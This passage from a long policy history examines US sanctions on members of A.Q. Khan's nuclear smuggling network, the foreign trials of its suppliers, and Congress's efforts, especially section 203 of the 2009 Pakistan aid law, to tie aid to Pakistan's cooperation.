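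On 12 January 2009 the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies. The formal notice in the Federal Register, the State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), lists them by nationality:

- Pakistan: Khan, Mohammed Farooq and Muhammad Nasim ud Din;
- Turkey: Selim Alguadis, Kursad Zafer Cire and the companies EKA and ETI;
- Britain: Peter and Paul Griffin;
- Germany: Gotthard Lerch and Gerhard Wisser;
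- Malaysia: Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain;
- Sri Lanka: Buhary Tahir;
- Switzerland: Daniel Geiges;
- South Africa: the company Tradefin Engineering.

Executive Order 12938 applied to all 16 people and companies for two years. The Export-Import Bank Act applied to all of them except Tradefin, and the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act applied to ten people and the two Turkish companies. The asset freeze under Executive Order 13382 applied to ten people, including Khan, Farooq and Tahir.

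In 2001, Bush waived the Export-Import Bank Act's nuclear restriction "with respect to" Pakistan, but his officials later used the same section of the law to penalize three Pakistanis. They evidently thought the waiver protected the country but not its citizens.

The Malaysians sanctioned included Shah Hakim, chief executive of Scomi, the parent company of the factory that had made the centrifuge parts. Malaysia's police had said that the factory's managers did not know what they were making, but the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act applies only to people who knew.

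Lerch, Wisser and Geiges were not sanctioned under that act, though they were under the others, and the department would not say why. The U.S. Code suggests two possible reasons. The act requires a contribution through exports, which may have been harder to prove against them. It also lets the president drop the penalty if a person's own government has taken effective action, "including appropriate penalties". By then courts in Germany and South Africa had convicted all three men, while Pakistan had pardoned Khan.

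The State Department took care to spare Pakistan embarrassment. In another secret cable, also titled *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), it told every American embassy to stress that no government faced sanctions. If journalists asked why, spokesmen were to reply that the laws in use "do not target countries". This was true of the measures the department had chosen, but its lawyers had just reviewed a law that does target countries. The embassy in Islamabad was to give Pakistan at most four hours' notice and to praise its efforts to shut down the network and restrict Khan's movements.

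### The five-year delay and the relief for Tahir

Almost five years passed between Khan's confession and the designations. In its prepared explanation, the department said that the case was complex, that information kept arriving as other countries finished their investigations, and that it wanted to sanction the group together. This is plausible for some of the foreign businessmen, since the South African and German convictions came in 2007 and 2008.

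That explanation fits Khan poorly, because his role had been public since February 2004. Washington could have sanctioned him at once under Executive Order 12938, as it had KRL, and added others later. The delay also weakened the asset freeze, because anyone with money in the United States had years to move it. Politics may also have played a part. Musharraf had resigned in August 2008, so sanctions in January 2009 could not embarrass him in office, though no official gave this as a reason.

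In December 2019 the State Department ended the penalties on Tahir under the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act and the Export-Import Bank Act, according to a Federal Register extract published by Visual Compliance (2019), a company that helps exporters check their customers. The extract also mentions his place on the Treasury's list of people with frozen assets, but does not make clear whether the freeze ended then. The two-year measures under Executive Order 12938 should have lapsed in 2011.

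The extract gives no reason for the decision. Under the 1994 act, the government can end a penalty without a waiver only if it has reliable information that the person has stopped helping weapons programmes and reliable assurances that he will not start again. The department had presumably concluded that Tahir met both conditions.

### The criminal cases abroad

American sanctions could restrict business, but only a criminal justice system could imprison anyone, so the fates of the network's members depended heavily on which country they were in.

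In Germany, prosecutors accused Lerch, an engineer, of breaking weapons and export laws by helping Libya build an enrichment plant. His first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over undisclosed evidence. In October 2008 a court in Stuttgart sentenced him to five and a half years after he confessed as part of a deal. He had already spent a long time in custody.

South Africa charged Wisser and Geiges with nuclear and export offences over equipment that Tradefin had built to feed uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges. Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, became a prosecution witness, and the state dropped its charges against him. Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007 and received an 18-year suspended sentence with three years of supervision at home. Geiges pleaded guilty the next year and received a 13-year suspended sentence, so neither man had to serve a prison term.

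Malaysia arrested Tahir in May 2004 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial, and released him in June 2008. It never tried him, but he spent far longer in detention than Wisser or Geiges.

Swiss authorities suspected Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, of breaking the country's law on war materials. Urs had supervised the work at the Malaysian factory. The evidence included designs for centrifuges and nuclear weapons. American officials pressed Switzerland to hand the material over or destroy it, and in November 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered it destroyed. When the president, Pascal Couchepin, announced this in May 2008, he said the government had wanted to keep the designs from terrorists and other states. A parliamentary committee later criticised the government for destroying the whole file when it could have removed the weapon designs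 and kept the rest for the trial.

Destroying the files also protected American secrets. In January 2009 Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had given the CIA information about the network. The Swiss cabinet had already refused to let prosecutors investigate the family's work for a foreign intelligence service. When the State Department announced its sanctions, which left out the Tinners, its spokesmen were to answer "no comment" if journalists asked whether the United States had requested the destruction of the files or had spared the Tinners because they were its spies.

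Prosecutors later found copies of some of the papers, and the case continued. In 2012 the Tinners accepted a shortened procedure in which they admitted the main charges. The court sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41 months, about as long as each had already spent in custody. Friedrich received a suspended sentence of 24 months.

The Swiss case involved a bargain like the one Washington accepted with Pakistan. A government can learn a great deal from an informer inside a smuggling ring, but it may then have to protect him from prosecution. In the Swiss case, the information helped investigators stop a shipment, which is a stronger justification than Pakistan could offer for pardoning Khan.

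### Whether the penalties deterred anyone

The State Department said its sanctions would help deter others but offered no evidence. No comparable network has come to light since, although that could equally be because governments improved their export controls or watched known dealers more closely. A new network might also remain hidden for years, as Khan's did.

The penalties probably mattered most to businessmen with legitimate trade to lose. An asset freeze stops Americans from dealing with the person, and many foreign banks avoid anyone on the Treasury's list. An electronics company or the head of an international engineering group could lose far more from this than Khan could. Years in custody would worry a middleman too, but the South African sentences showed that a man could help equip an enrichment plant and stay out of prison. Urs Tinner's admission may also have deterred smugglers,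 since it showed that a trusted partner might be working for the CIA.

The penalties were much weaker for people living under a government that would protect them. American prosecutors were able to convict Karni because he flew to Colorado for a skiing holiday. In April 2005 a grand jury in Washington also indicted his customer in Islamabad, Humayun Khan, who is not related to A.Q. Khan. Humayun Khan faced up to 35 years in prison if convicted on every charge, but he remained free in Pakistan. Pakistan, not the United States, took away A.Q. Khan's freedom of movement for years.

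The private warning of January 2009 gave Pakistan a reason to stop any future transfer of weapon designs, because it threatened the return of every nuclear sanction from the 1990s. Pakistan's leaders could doubt the threat, since only the president could make the necessary determination and earlier presidents had worked hard to keep aid flowing. The warning was weaker for centrifuge sales, because section 9001 let a president waive the penalty without certifying that national security required it.

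## How Congress tried to tie aid to cooperation

Between 2004 and 2009, members of Congress tried several times to make aid to Pakistan depend on its help in investigating Khan's network. Unlike sanctions, which punish a country for what it has already done, a condition on aid lets it keep the money by doing something new, such as allowing American officials to question Khan. Congress enacted a condition about nuclear supplier networks in 2009, but Pakistan could meet it without making Khan available for questioning, and the secretary of state could waive it.

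### The money

The Bush administration's $3 billion package was to run for five years from fiscal 2005, which began in October 2004. Congress approves such money one year at a time, so it could attach conditions each year.

Pakistan received far more than the package promised. The annual figures in *Pakistan Assistance* (2011), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, add up to about $5.9 billion in aid for fiscal years 2005 to 2009. The United States paid Pakistan another $4.3 billion in those years, mainly to reimburse its army for operations against militants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* (2012), the United States had pledged more than $30 billion in aid since 1948, two-thirds of it in the decade after September 2001.

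### The first attempts, 2004 to 2007

In July 2004 Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, introduced a bill to impose sanctions on Pakistan unless the president certified that Pakistan had disclosed what it knew about the network and given full access to the suspects, including Khan. The Arms Control Association reported that Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, defended Pakistan. Congress did not act on the bill.

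Congress did revise an existing reporting requirement that year to show its concern about Pakistan's cooperation. The revised requirement made American officials report to Congress but required nothing of Pakistan, and because it carried no penalty, no waiver was needed.

Two bills in 2005 would have gone further. S. 12, introduced in the Senate in January, offered Pakistan $797 million in economic and military aid. The president would first have had to certify that none of it would go to anyone "opposing or undermining" American efforts against nuclear proliferation. The Congressional Research Service mentions no waiver. Even so, the president could have met the condition easily, because it concerned who received the money, not what Pakistan disclosed. The Senate did not pass the bill.

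Gary Ackerman's bill of April 2005, the U.S. Congress' *Pakistan Proliferation Accountability Act of 2005* (2005), or H.R. 1553, was much stricter. It would have stopped military aid, arms sales and export licences for military equipment until the president certified that:

- Pakistan had given the United States "unrestricted opportunities to interview" Khan;
- Pakistan had met the IAEA's requests for documents, equipment and access to people;
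- the United States had worked out the network's full scope and any connection to al-Qaeda, and had confirmed with the IAEA that the network no longer existed.

The bill exempted a few kinds of assistance but gave the president no general waiver. It was also a flawed incentive, because Pakistan could have let Americans question Khan for weeks and still lost access to American weapons if the investigators couldn't trace every supplier in Malaysia or Turkey. The House never passed the bill.

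The Congressional Research Service outlined a narrower option that May, in which the United States could withhold only the weapons that Pakistan valued most and that had little use against terrorists, such as F-16s, until Pakistan cooperated fully over Khan. The Service thought such a bargain would work best in secret. But in March, shortly after Pakistan said it might send centrifuge parts to the IAEA, the administration had already announced that it would sell the aircraft. Asked about the timing, an official would not discuss the diplomacy but said Pakistan was "offering good cooperation". The Service could not tell whether the sale was a reward for that cooperation.

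Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007, and the House quickly passed two relevant measures. Dawn's *Another US bill may seek surrender of Dr Khan* reported that one would have required the president to identify countries that had cooperated with the network and punish them. That measure then went to the Senate, but when the State Department sanctioned Khan's associates two years later, it used older laws.

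The other measure was a bill to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and a version of it became law that August. The House text criticised Pakistan over nuclear proliferation, but its condition on military aid concerned the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Dawn reported that the criticism was likely to worry the Pakistani government, which had helped to expose the network relying on an American assurance that nobody would blame the state for one man's actions. If the United States did give that assurance, Pakistan had some reason to see any later condition about Khan as a broken promise.

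### The House bill of 2009

The court order that freed Khan in February 2009 revived the issue. A month later Jane Harman, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to restrict military aid. In *Introductory Statement on H.R. 1463* (Harman, 2009), she said that learning what the network had done was one of the most important challenges facing American intelligence. Howard Berman, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, included much of her bill's language in his larger aid bill, H.R. 1886.

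In committee that May, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, proposed an amendment that named Khan and called for Pakistan to monitor his movements. Berman rejected it but accepted a demand for direct access to "Pakistani nationals" involved in the networks. A press release from McCaul's office, *McCaul Amendment Gives U.S. Direct Access to Pakistani Nuclear Intelligence* (2009), said the phrase referred to Khan. Its title was premature, because the provision required access only "as necessary" and let the president waive the whole condition.

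The House passed the bill in June. According to Vote Smart's transcript of her speech, Harman defended its access clause against members of both chambers who called such requirements "overly restrictive and counterproductive". The Senate's version had no such clause. Its conditions on military aid covered terrorism and the army's interference in politics, but not nuclear networks, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act of 2009* (2009). The negotiators who merged the two bills therefore had to find a compromise between including the House's clause and omitting it.

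### What section 203 required

The *Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act of 2009*, which Obama signed on 15 October 2009, authorised $1.5 billion a year in civilian aid for five years, with no nuclear condition. Section 203 set conditions on military aid. For fiscal years 2011 to 2014, Pakistan could receive no "security-related assistance" until the secretary of state certified that it was "continuing to cooperate" in dismantling nuclear supplier networks, that it was making significant efforts against terrorist groups, and that its security forces were not subverting politics or the courts.

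The nuclear condition was weaker in several ways than section 206 of the House bill, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1886* (2009).

| Subject | House bill | Final law | What the House gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Cooperation "including, as necessary, providing direct access" to Pakistanis in the networks | Cooperation "such as providing relevant information from or direct access to" them | Access as a requirement whenever it was necessary |
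| Decision | By the president, at the start of each fiscal year | By the secretary of state, under the president's direction, at any time in the year | A fixed date and the president's own signature |
| Explanation | Consultation with Congress, then an unclassified written justification | None required by section 203 | A public account of the evidence |
| Money | Military aid, including a fund for fighting insurgents | Military aid without that fund | Most of the money |
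| Waiver | 15 days' notice | 7 days' notice, which could be secret | Eight days in which to object |

The change from "including, as necessary" to "such as" mattered most. Suppose American officials wanted to ask Khan who had copies of the network's compact bomb design, and Pakistan offered a written summary of his answers instead. Under the House bill, the president would have had to decide whether direct access was necessary, and if it was, Pakistan would not have met the condition. Under the final law, relevant information from Khan was an example of cooperation, so the summary could be enough. Pakistan had been passing on such answers since 2004.

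Both texts also used the phrase "continuing to cooperate", which implied that Pakistan's existing conduct was acceptable. The House had wanted the law's principles for the relationship to include letting American investigators question suspected proliferators and limiting the suspects' travel. The final law instead called for "full cooperation" against proliferation, without mentioning investigators or travel.

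The final law was tougher than the House bill in one respect. From fiscal 2012, it also barred new government offers to sell Pakistan major military equipment, and new licences to export it there, until the secretary made the same certification. This restriction came from the Senate and could affect weapons Pakistan bought with its own money.

The waiver applied to aid and arms sales. The secretary of state had to decide that it was "important to the national security interests of the United States" and give seven congressional committees written reasons seven days in advance. "Important" is an easier test to meet than "vital," which some waivers of nuclear sanctions require. The committees could object during those seven days, but the section gave them no power to stop the waiver.

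### The reaction in Pakistan

The compromise still caused an uproar in Pakistan. In early October 2009 the army's senior commanders publicly objected to clauses that they said affected national security, and opposition politicians attacked the bill in parliament. Besides the language on Khan, many Pakistanis resented the conditions on terrorism and a requirement that American officials report on civilian control of the army, including over promotions.

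John Kerry, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, consulted Pakistan's foreign minister and its ambassador, Husain Haqqani, who had criticised Musharraf's handling of Khan in 2004. Kerry and Berman then published a joint explanation of the bill in the Congressional Record, under the title *Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act of 2009* (2009), the day before Obama signed it. They denied any wish to infringe Pakistan's sovereignty or manage its army. They wrote that the nuclear condition reflected their understanding that the two governments' current efforts against proliferation "will continue".

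This reassured Pakistan but removed whatever pressure remained in the clause, because the law's main sponsors had now described the existing level of cooperation as the standard, even though American investigators had still not met Khan. The Obama administration had also wanted changes. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Admiral Mullen had raised concerns in April, and in September they wrote that the revised bill addressed the main ones.

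### Certifications and waivers

The administration certified Pakistan's cooperation once and then relied on waivers.

- **Fiscal 2011.** Hillary Clinton signed the certification on 18 March 2011. It released military grants for which the administration had requested $296 million.
- **Fiscal 2012.** The year began with neither a certification nor a waiver. On 13 September 2012, less than three weeks before it ended, the State Department formally told Congress that it was waiving the conditions.
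- **Fiscal 2013.** Deputy Secretary of State Thomas Nides signed a waiver on 15 February 2013, according to DDTC's *Notice to Exporters* (2013), a notice from the department's arms export office.

It is unclear what the administration decided for fiscal 2014, the last year that section 203 covered.

Rediff (2011) pointed out that Clinton's certification came two days after Pakistan released Raymond Davis, an American who had shot two men dead in Lahore. The timing suggests that the administration may have delayed it because of the dispute over Davis. Six months before the certification, Munter had told senators that he would renew American requests to interview Khan, and Pakistan had answered that the matter was closed. Clinton could still lawfully certify cooperation because the law did not require an interview. Her certificate copied the law's wording, including both of its examples, so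 it did not show whether Pakistan had provided access, information or something else. The department's supporting memorandum was secret.

Little of the aid depended on the certification. GAO calculated that it covered almost 10 per cent of the $3 billion requested for fiscal 2011. The counterinsurgency fund, which was exempt, accounted for another $1.2 billion, four times as much as the military grants. The House's wording would have made about half of the request depend on Pakistan's cooperation. Neither version covered the reimbursements to Pakistan's army.

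The 2012 waiver covered more money, about $2 billion according to Dawn, because it also set aside conditions in that year's spending law. Under that law, Pakistan's government could receive none of the money unless the secretary of state certified, among other things, that the government was "preventing the proliferation of nuclear-related material and expertise". The secretary could waive this requirement too, according to *Pakistan* (Kronstadt 2013), a survey of aid conditions for Congress. The requirement applied to far more money than section 203 did, but it concerned new leaks, so Pakistan could meet it without explaining the old ones.

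### Whether Pakistan lost any money over Khan

No public evidence shows that the United States ever withheld money because Pakistan had failed to cooperate over Khan's network. Section 203 did, however, have a practical effect in fiscal 2012. DDTC's *Notice to Exporters* (2011) advised companies in October 2011 not to apply for licences to sell major military equipment to Pakistan, because there was neither a certification nor a waiver. The obstacle remained for more than 11 months.

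But the quarrel behind the delay was about terrorism. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, and that September Mullen accused the ISI of supporting insurgents who attacked Americans in Afghanistan. In November NATO forces killed two dozen Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. When the administration issued its waiver in 2012, it refused for the first time to declare that Pakistan was making progress towards ending alleged military support for militants, Dawn reported. The department waived all the conditions together, so it did not have to say whether Pakistan had met the nuclear one.

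Section 203 no longer restricts anything, because it covers only fiscal years that have passed. Conditions in annual spending laws also lapse unless Congress renews them. The permanent nuclear laws remain in 2026: the Pressler Amendment, which Bush waived in 2001, and the sanctions on countries that transfer nuclear technology or test a bomb. None of these laws makes aid depend on an interview with a member of Khan's network or on the release of Pakistan's purchasing records.

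### What would have made a condition bind

Under Section 203, the State Department had to judge whether Pakistan was cooperating, even though the department wanted the aid to continue. Officials can nearly always find some cooperation to cite, but they would find it much harder to certify an interview that never took place. Congress could also have asked for the supplier records that Sherman wanted.

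The Pressler Amendment allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified that the country did not possess a nuclear device. This precise test led to the aid cut-off of 1990, but only after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Precise wording makes a doubtful certification more embarrassing, but it cannot force a president to give up an ally he thinks he needs.

Congress was unlikely to pass a condition without a waiver during a war in Afghanistan, so including one was not necessarily a mistake. A waiver's effect depends on what an official must do to use it. Section 203 let Clinton give her reasons in secret. If she had instead needed to state publicly each year that Pakistan was still refusing an interview, she could have continued the aid, but Congress and the public would have known what the United States was accepting in return.

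Pakistan also had to be able to earn the money through its own actions, which Ackerman's bill did not guarantee. Congress could have withheld a fixed share of military aid until investigators had questioned Khan, then released it whether or not they had finished mapping the network. The share would also have had to be large enough to outweigh Pakistan's reasons for protecting him. The $296 million at stake in 2011 was about a fifth of what the United States had reimbursed Pakistan the year before.

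## Whether pressing Pakistan would have cost counterterrorism cooperation

Defenders of the Bush administration say that if the United States had pressed Pakistan harder over Khan, it would have lost Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Critics reply that Pakistan had its own reasons to fight al-Qaeda and would have kept doing so. Neither side can prove its case, because Washington never made anything Pakistan wanted conditional on letting outsiders question Khan.

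People often argue about this as if the only alternatives were full sanctions and no pressure at all. In fact Washington could have:

- asked privately for an interview with Khan or for the network's supplier records, with no penalty for refusing;
- held back weapons that Pakistan wanted but did not need for fighting terrorists;
- held back some or all of its aid;
- reimposed the nuclear sanctions of the 1990s.

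Whether each of these was worth trying depends on how likely Pakistan was to agree, how likely it was to retaliate, and how much either would have mattered. If a private request had a one-in-ten chance of producing an interview and almost no chance of provoking Pakistan, it would have been worth making. An aid cut with an even chance of producing an interview could still have been a mistake if it was just as likely to lead Pakistan to close the roads that supplied American troops in Afghanistan.

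### The options compared in 2005

In May 2005 the Congressional Research Service compared four policies towards Pakistan.

| Policy | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Pakistan's refusal over Khan in return for the most help against terrorism | Pakistan would have less reason to fear that Washington would abandon it again, so it might confront militants more readily | Few benefits for nonproliferation, and no guarantee that Pakistan would keep helping |
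| Rely on international measures against smuggling | These could stop shipments without penalising Pakistan | They depend on other governments' willingness to act and work less well without Khan's information |
| Hold back valuable weapons until Pakistan cooperated over Khan and obeyed American export law | Probably the least risky way to apply pressure | Pakistan could reduce its help against terrorism until it got the weapons |
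| Reimpose sanctions | None stated | Neither Congress as a whole nor the administration was interested, and the president would resist |

The Service thought that accepting Pakistan's refusal came closest to existing policy, and it doubted that this policy was achieving as much as its supporters hoped. The administration had not yet obtained full cooperation against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Musharraf might have provoked a fatal backlash from nationalists and Islamists in his own army if he had tried to shut down every militant group, so American leniency over Khan could not secure help that he felt too weak to give.

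The Service warned that if Washington held back weapons, Pakistan could "turn the tables". If Pakistan's leaders believed that Washington needed them more than they needed Washington, they could offer less help against terrorism and demand the weapons in return for restoring it. The Service saw a possible example in December 2004, when Musharraf visited Washington to ask for F-16 fighters. He told reporters that the trail of Osama bin Laden had gone cold, blamed this largely on reduced American operations in Afghanistan, and sounded less keen on using his own troops to hunt for al-Qaeda.

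The Service also thought that Musharraf's political weakness at home might give the United States the advantage if it pressed him. The administration had drawn the opposite conclusion, since a ruler who depended on foreign support might fall under pressure.

### What Pakistan gave

Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda was substantial. In July 2004 its security forces arrested Ahmed Khalfan Ghailani, whom the United States wanted for the 1998 bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. They also arrested Muhammad Naeem Noor Khan, a computer engineer whose files showed that al-Qaeda had studied financial buildings in New York and Washington. In May 2005 they caught Abu Faraj al-Libbi, whom American officials described as al-Qaeda's third-ranking leader. By July 2006 Pakistan had killed or captured more than 800 members of al-Qaeda, according to testimony by John Hillen, an assistant secretary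 of state, in the House Committee on International Relations' *Proposed Sale of F-16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan* (2006).

That total does not show what the United States gained from the pardon, because Hillen did not say how many of the 800 came after February 2004. Pakistan had made its two most important captures before then: Abu Zubaydah in 2002 and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, in 2003.

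Pakistan also fought in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. In March 2004 its army attacked foreign militants and their local allies near Wana, in South Waziristan. The fighting went badly, and in April the army made peace with the local commander, Nek Muhammad. It made a similar agreement in North Waziristan in September 2006. Dan Burton, an Indiana Republican, told the 2006 hearing that Pakistan had 80,000 troops near the border and had lost 400 of them. Pakistan's navy was then commanding an international naval force that supported the war in Afghanistan. Afghanistan is landlocked, and most supplies for American forces there came through the Pakistani port of Karachi and continued by road.

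Pakistan gave much less help against the Afghan Taliban. In June 2004 Zalmay Khalilzad, the American ambassador in Kabul, said Taliban-led fighters were still operating from safe havens in Pakistan. Haqqani argued that Washington's public praise had made this worse by letting Pakistan's generals believe they could pursue contradictory policies and keep American support.

In May 2011 American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, a town where he had lived for more than five years, about a mile from Pakistan's main military academy. American officials said they had no evidence that Pakistan's leaders knew he was there. Even so, the discovery weakened the claim that the United States had to spare Pakistan over Khan for the sake of the hunt, since it found its most important target without Pakistan's knowledge.

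The difference between Pakistan's record on al-Qaeda and its record on the Taliban suggests that pressure would have put some kinds of cooperation at more risk than others. Al-Qaeda had called for Musharraf's overthrow, and Pakistan accused al-Libbi of organising the attempts to kill him in December 2003. Musharraf would hardly have stopped hunting such men because Washington had asked to see Khan. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, said at the hearing that self-interest partly explained Pakistan's stand against radical Islamists. Pakistan could more easily have withheld help that mainly benefited the Americans, such as use of the supply roads and the unpopular operations in the tribal areas.

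### The F-16 sale of March 2005

The F-16 is the clearest example of something Pakistan badly wanted and Washington controlled. Pakistan bought 40 of the fighters in the 1980s and ordered more, but the 1990 cut-off stopped delivery of 28. *Combat Aircraft Sales to South Asia* (Bolkcom, Grimmett and Kronstadt, 2005) reported estimates that Pakistan might then buy between 18 and 71. Pakistan wanted the planes mainly because of India. The paper judged them "over-designed" for fighting insurgents, against whom attack helicopters and drones would be more useful.

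Washington could therefore have delayed the sale without much harm to the campaign against al-Qaeda. But the threat of delay had limits, because Sweden was reportedly ready to offer Pakistan its Gripen fighter and Pakistan was already developing another plane with China. Boese (2005) reported in *Pakistan, India Get Green Light to Buy U.S. Fighter Jets* that the American manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, also wanted a quick deal because its last F-16 order would run out in 2008.

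The decision came during a busy few weeks:

- On 16 March Rice visited Islamabad and told Pakistanis that the United States would be "a friend for life". The next day she said there was "good cooperation" over Khan's network.
- On 23 March, 20 members of the House wrote to Bush opposing a sale.
- On 24 March Musharraf said that he might send centrifuge parts to the IAEA.
- On 25 March the administration announced that it would sell Pakistan F-16s.
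- On 1 April Kasuri said that Pakistan had agreed "in principle" to send centrifuges, but that the IAEA could not interview Khan or inspect Pakistan's nuclear facilities.

Pakistan was already giving the IAEA some help. Kerr reports in *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* that the agency's inspectors had taken samples at several places in the country.

A columnist for Rediff wrote that the Americans had reportedly asked for the centrifuges during Rice's visit, and that diplomats were calling the F-16s a reward. Dawn's *F-16 sale not linked to Iran-US row* (2005) reports that Kasuri said the sale had nothing to do with the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The timing makes some connection likely, though the IAEA had been asking for the parts for months. If there was a bargain, the United States gained little from it. The parts only strengthened a conclusion the IAEA had nearly reached,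 and Pakistan still denied access to Khan and its purchasing records.

The announcement did not commit Washington to deliver anything. Pakistan cancelled a larger order for financial reasons after the earthquake of October 2005. The United States sent two older planes that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia Cleared for U.S. Arms Buys*, but it did not notify Congress of the main sale of 36 new planes until 28 June 2006. With weapons and upgrades, the package was worth about $5 billion. The administration could have asked Pakistan for more on Khan at any time in the 15 months between the announcement and the notification.

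It did set strict conditions on the sale, but they were meant to protect the planes' technology, above all from China. Hillen told the House Committee on International Relations that Pakistan would receive nothing until it had complied with an American security plan. American personnel would monitor the planes in Pakistan, and inventories would take place twice a year. Pakistan would need American permission to fly the planes abroad and could not use contractors to maintain them. Hillen said the plan greatly exceeded the US Air Force's own standards, and that Pakistan had been "extremely cooperative".

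These conditions are the best evidence that Washington had unused influence. Pakistan let Americans monitor its air bases because it wanted the planes, and it did not break off cooperation against al-Qaeda over the demand. An interview with Khan was harder to concede than an inventory of spare parts, because he might have implicated generals. But the administration used its leverage to protect the F-16, then announced the sale while Pakistan was still refusing the interview. That gave up most of the leverage it might have used to gain access to Khan, and it never learned whether Pakistan would have allowed the interview to get the planes.

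Congress did not take up the issue either. Ackerman's bill to stop arms sales until Americans could interview Khan had attracted 11 co-sponsors but died in committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pakistan to receive 36 F-16 fighter jets*. At the hearing he introduced a resolution to block the sale and asked why Pakistan would guard American technology better than its own. But the committee was angry mostly about the State Department's failure to consult it properly. Even Lantos, who had proposed sanctions over Khan in 2004, supported the sale itself.

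### Asher Karni and Humayun Khan

The case of Asher Karni, the South African salesman, tested how far Washington would press Pakistan over Humayun Khan, a much less famous man than A.Q. Khan. Humayun Khan, Karni's customer, was an Islamabad businessman whose company, Pakland, had long had ties to Pakistan's military. In 2003 he wanted 200 triggered spark gaps, high-speed electrical switches that can detonate a nuclear weapon. Hospitals also use them in machines that break up kidney stones.

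According to the Congressional Research Service, a French company and the American manufacturer, PerkinElmer, both asked Karni about an export licence. He then had a New Jersey company, Giza Technologies, buy the switches and ship them to South Africa, addressed to a hospital. South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the goods could go there without a licence. Karni's company received them and sent them on to Pakistan through Dubai. But an informant in South Africa had warned the American authorities. PerkinElmer had disabled the first 66 switches at their request, and federal agents followed the package to Islamabad.

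Karni had already sent oscilloscopes, which can record data from weapons tests. Agents traced one shipment beyond Humayun Khan to a Pakistani company called Al Technique. *Illegal Nuclear Deals Alleged* (Meyer, 2005) reports that an American official called the company a front for the nuclear weapons programme.

After Karni's arrest in January 2004, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments asked the State Department to clear a trip to Pakistan so they could question Humayun Khan and find the missing equipment. They did not get permission, and investigators complained that the trail was going cold. American officials raised the case with Pakistan's leaders, and Rice discussed the nuclear black market with Musharraf in March 2005. But several senior officials said that nobody had made the requests forcefully or in public.

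Humayun Khan denied any involvement. He told Meyer that someone else had ordered the goods, had them sent to his office and then taken them. He also said that Pakistani police had never questioned him, explaining, "They know us like we were relatives." The United States took two steps against him that required no action by Pakistan. A grand jury indicted him a few weeks later, and the Commerce Department eventually barred him, Pakland and Karni from American exports, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* records.

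The administration's fear of toppling Musharraf does not explain this restraint well. Few Pakistanis had heard of Humayun Khan, so an interview with two American agents would not have caused riots. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, thought Washington could have gained access by linking it to the $3 billion aid package and the F-16s.

A State Department official gave Meyer a better reason, which was that Pakistan might help keep nuclear components from reaching Iran but would never help Washington block Pakistan's own purchases. If that was right, the request for Humayun Khan was harder to grant than it looked, because it threatened Pakistan's own weapons programme. The case is therefore only weak evidence of how Pakistan would have responded to pressure over the sales to Iran and Libya, although it strongly supports the view that Washington was reluctant to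 press.

### The lesson of 1990

Both sides cite the aid cut-off of 1990. The administration's supporters say that it ended American influence in Pakistan and did nothing to stop the country's bomb program. They can also point to General Beg's reported threat to share nuclear technology with Iran. Rowen recalled hearing the threat months before the cut-off, while another source mentioned by the Congressional Research Service dates a similar threat to after it. Either account suggests that Pakistan might have responded to pressure over proliferation by sharing more nuclear technology.

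Critics answer that the penalty came too late. In his article for the Arms Control Association, Weiss cites a former CIA deputy director who said that Pakistan had the bomb by 1987. American officials told Benazir Bhutto in 1989 that they would not again certify that Pakistan had no bomb, but by then Pakistan would have had to dismantle weapons to keep its aid. Weiss concluded that setting nonproliferation aside may not achieve a government's other aims but will almost certainly lead to proliferation.

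The 1990 aid cut-off is a poor guide to what would have happened if Washington had pressed Pakistan in 2004, because the demands would have been so different. In 1990 Washington wanted Pakistan to give up weapons that its leaders thought essential against India, while in 2004 it could have asked for an interview or a box of invoices. The cut-off also left Pakistanis feeling discarded, whereas a request in 2004, with a clear promise of F-16s in return, would have given them a way to keep the relationship.

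Still, the episode weakens the case for withholding weapons. Washington withheld 28 fighters from Pakistan for eight years before agreeing to compensate it in cash and goods, including surplus wheat. In that time Pakistan built up and tested its nuclear arsenal, and failed to stop Khan from supplying Libya.

Scholars disagree about how hard the United States had tried before 1990. *Keeping the Bombs in the Family* (2015), by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, argues that Washington never simply tolerated the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, and that once it had failed to prevent them, it sought limits such as no tests and no transfers to other countries. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) is more critical of Washington. It treats Pakistan as a case of "sheltered pursuit", in which a great power protects a country's weapons programme because it needs that country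 for something else.

The two accounts are partly compatible, and together they fit the Khan case well. Pakistan did not test a bomb until India did in 1998. Washington could easily check the limit on testing because seismometers would detect an explosion. Khan broke the limit on exports, which was harder to check because centrifuge parts could leave in a container unseen. An interview with Khan was therefore more valuable than another promise of restraint, because it would have shown what Washington had been unable to see.

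### A claim of Saudi intervention

In October 2025, John Kiriakou, a former CIA counterterrorism officer who served in Pakistan, gave the Indian news agency ANI another explanation for American restraint. He said the United States could easily have killed Khan, but that Saudi Arabia had asked it to leave him alone. If he is right, the campaign against al-Qaeda mattered less to the decision than both sides have assumed.

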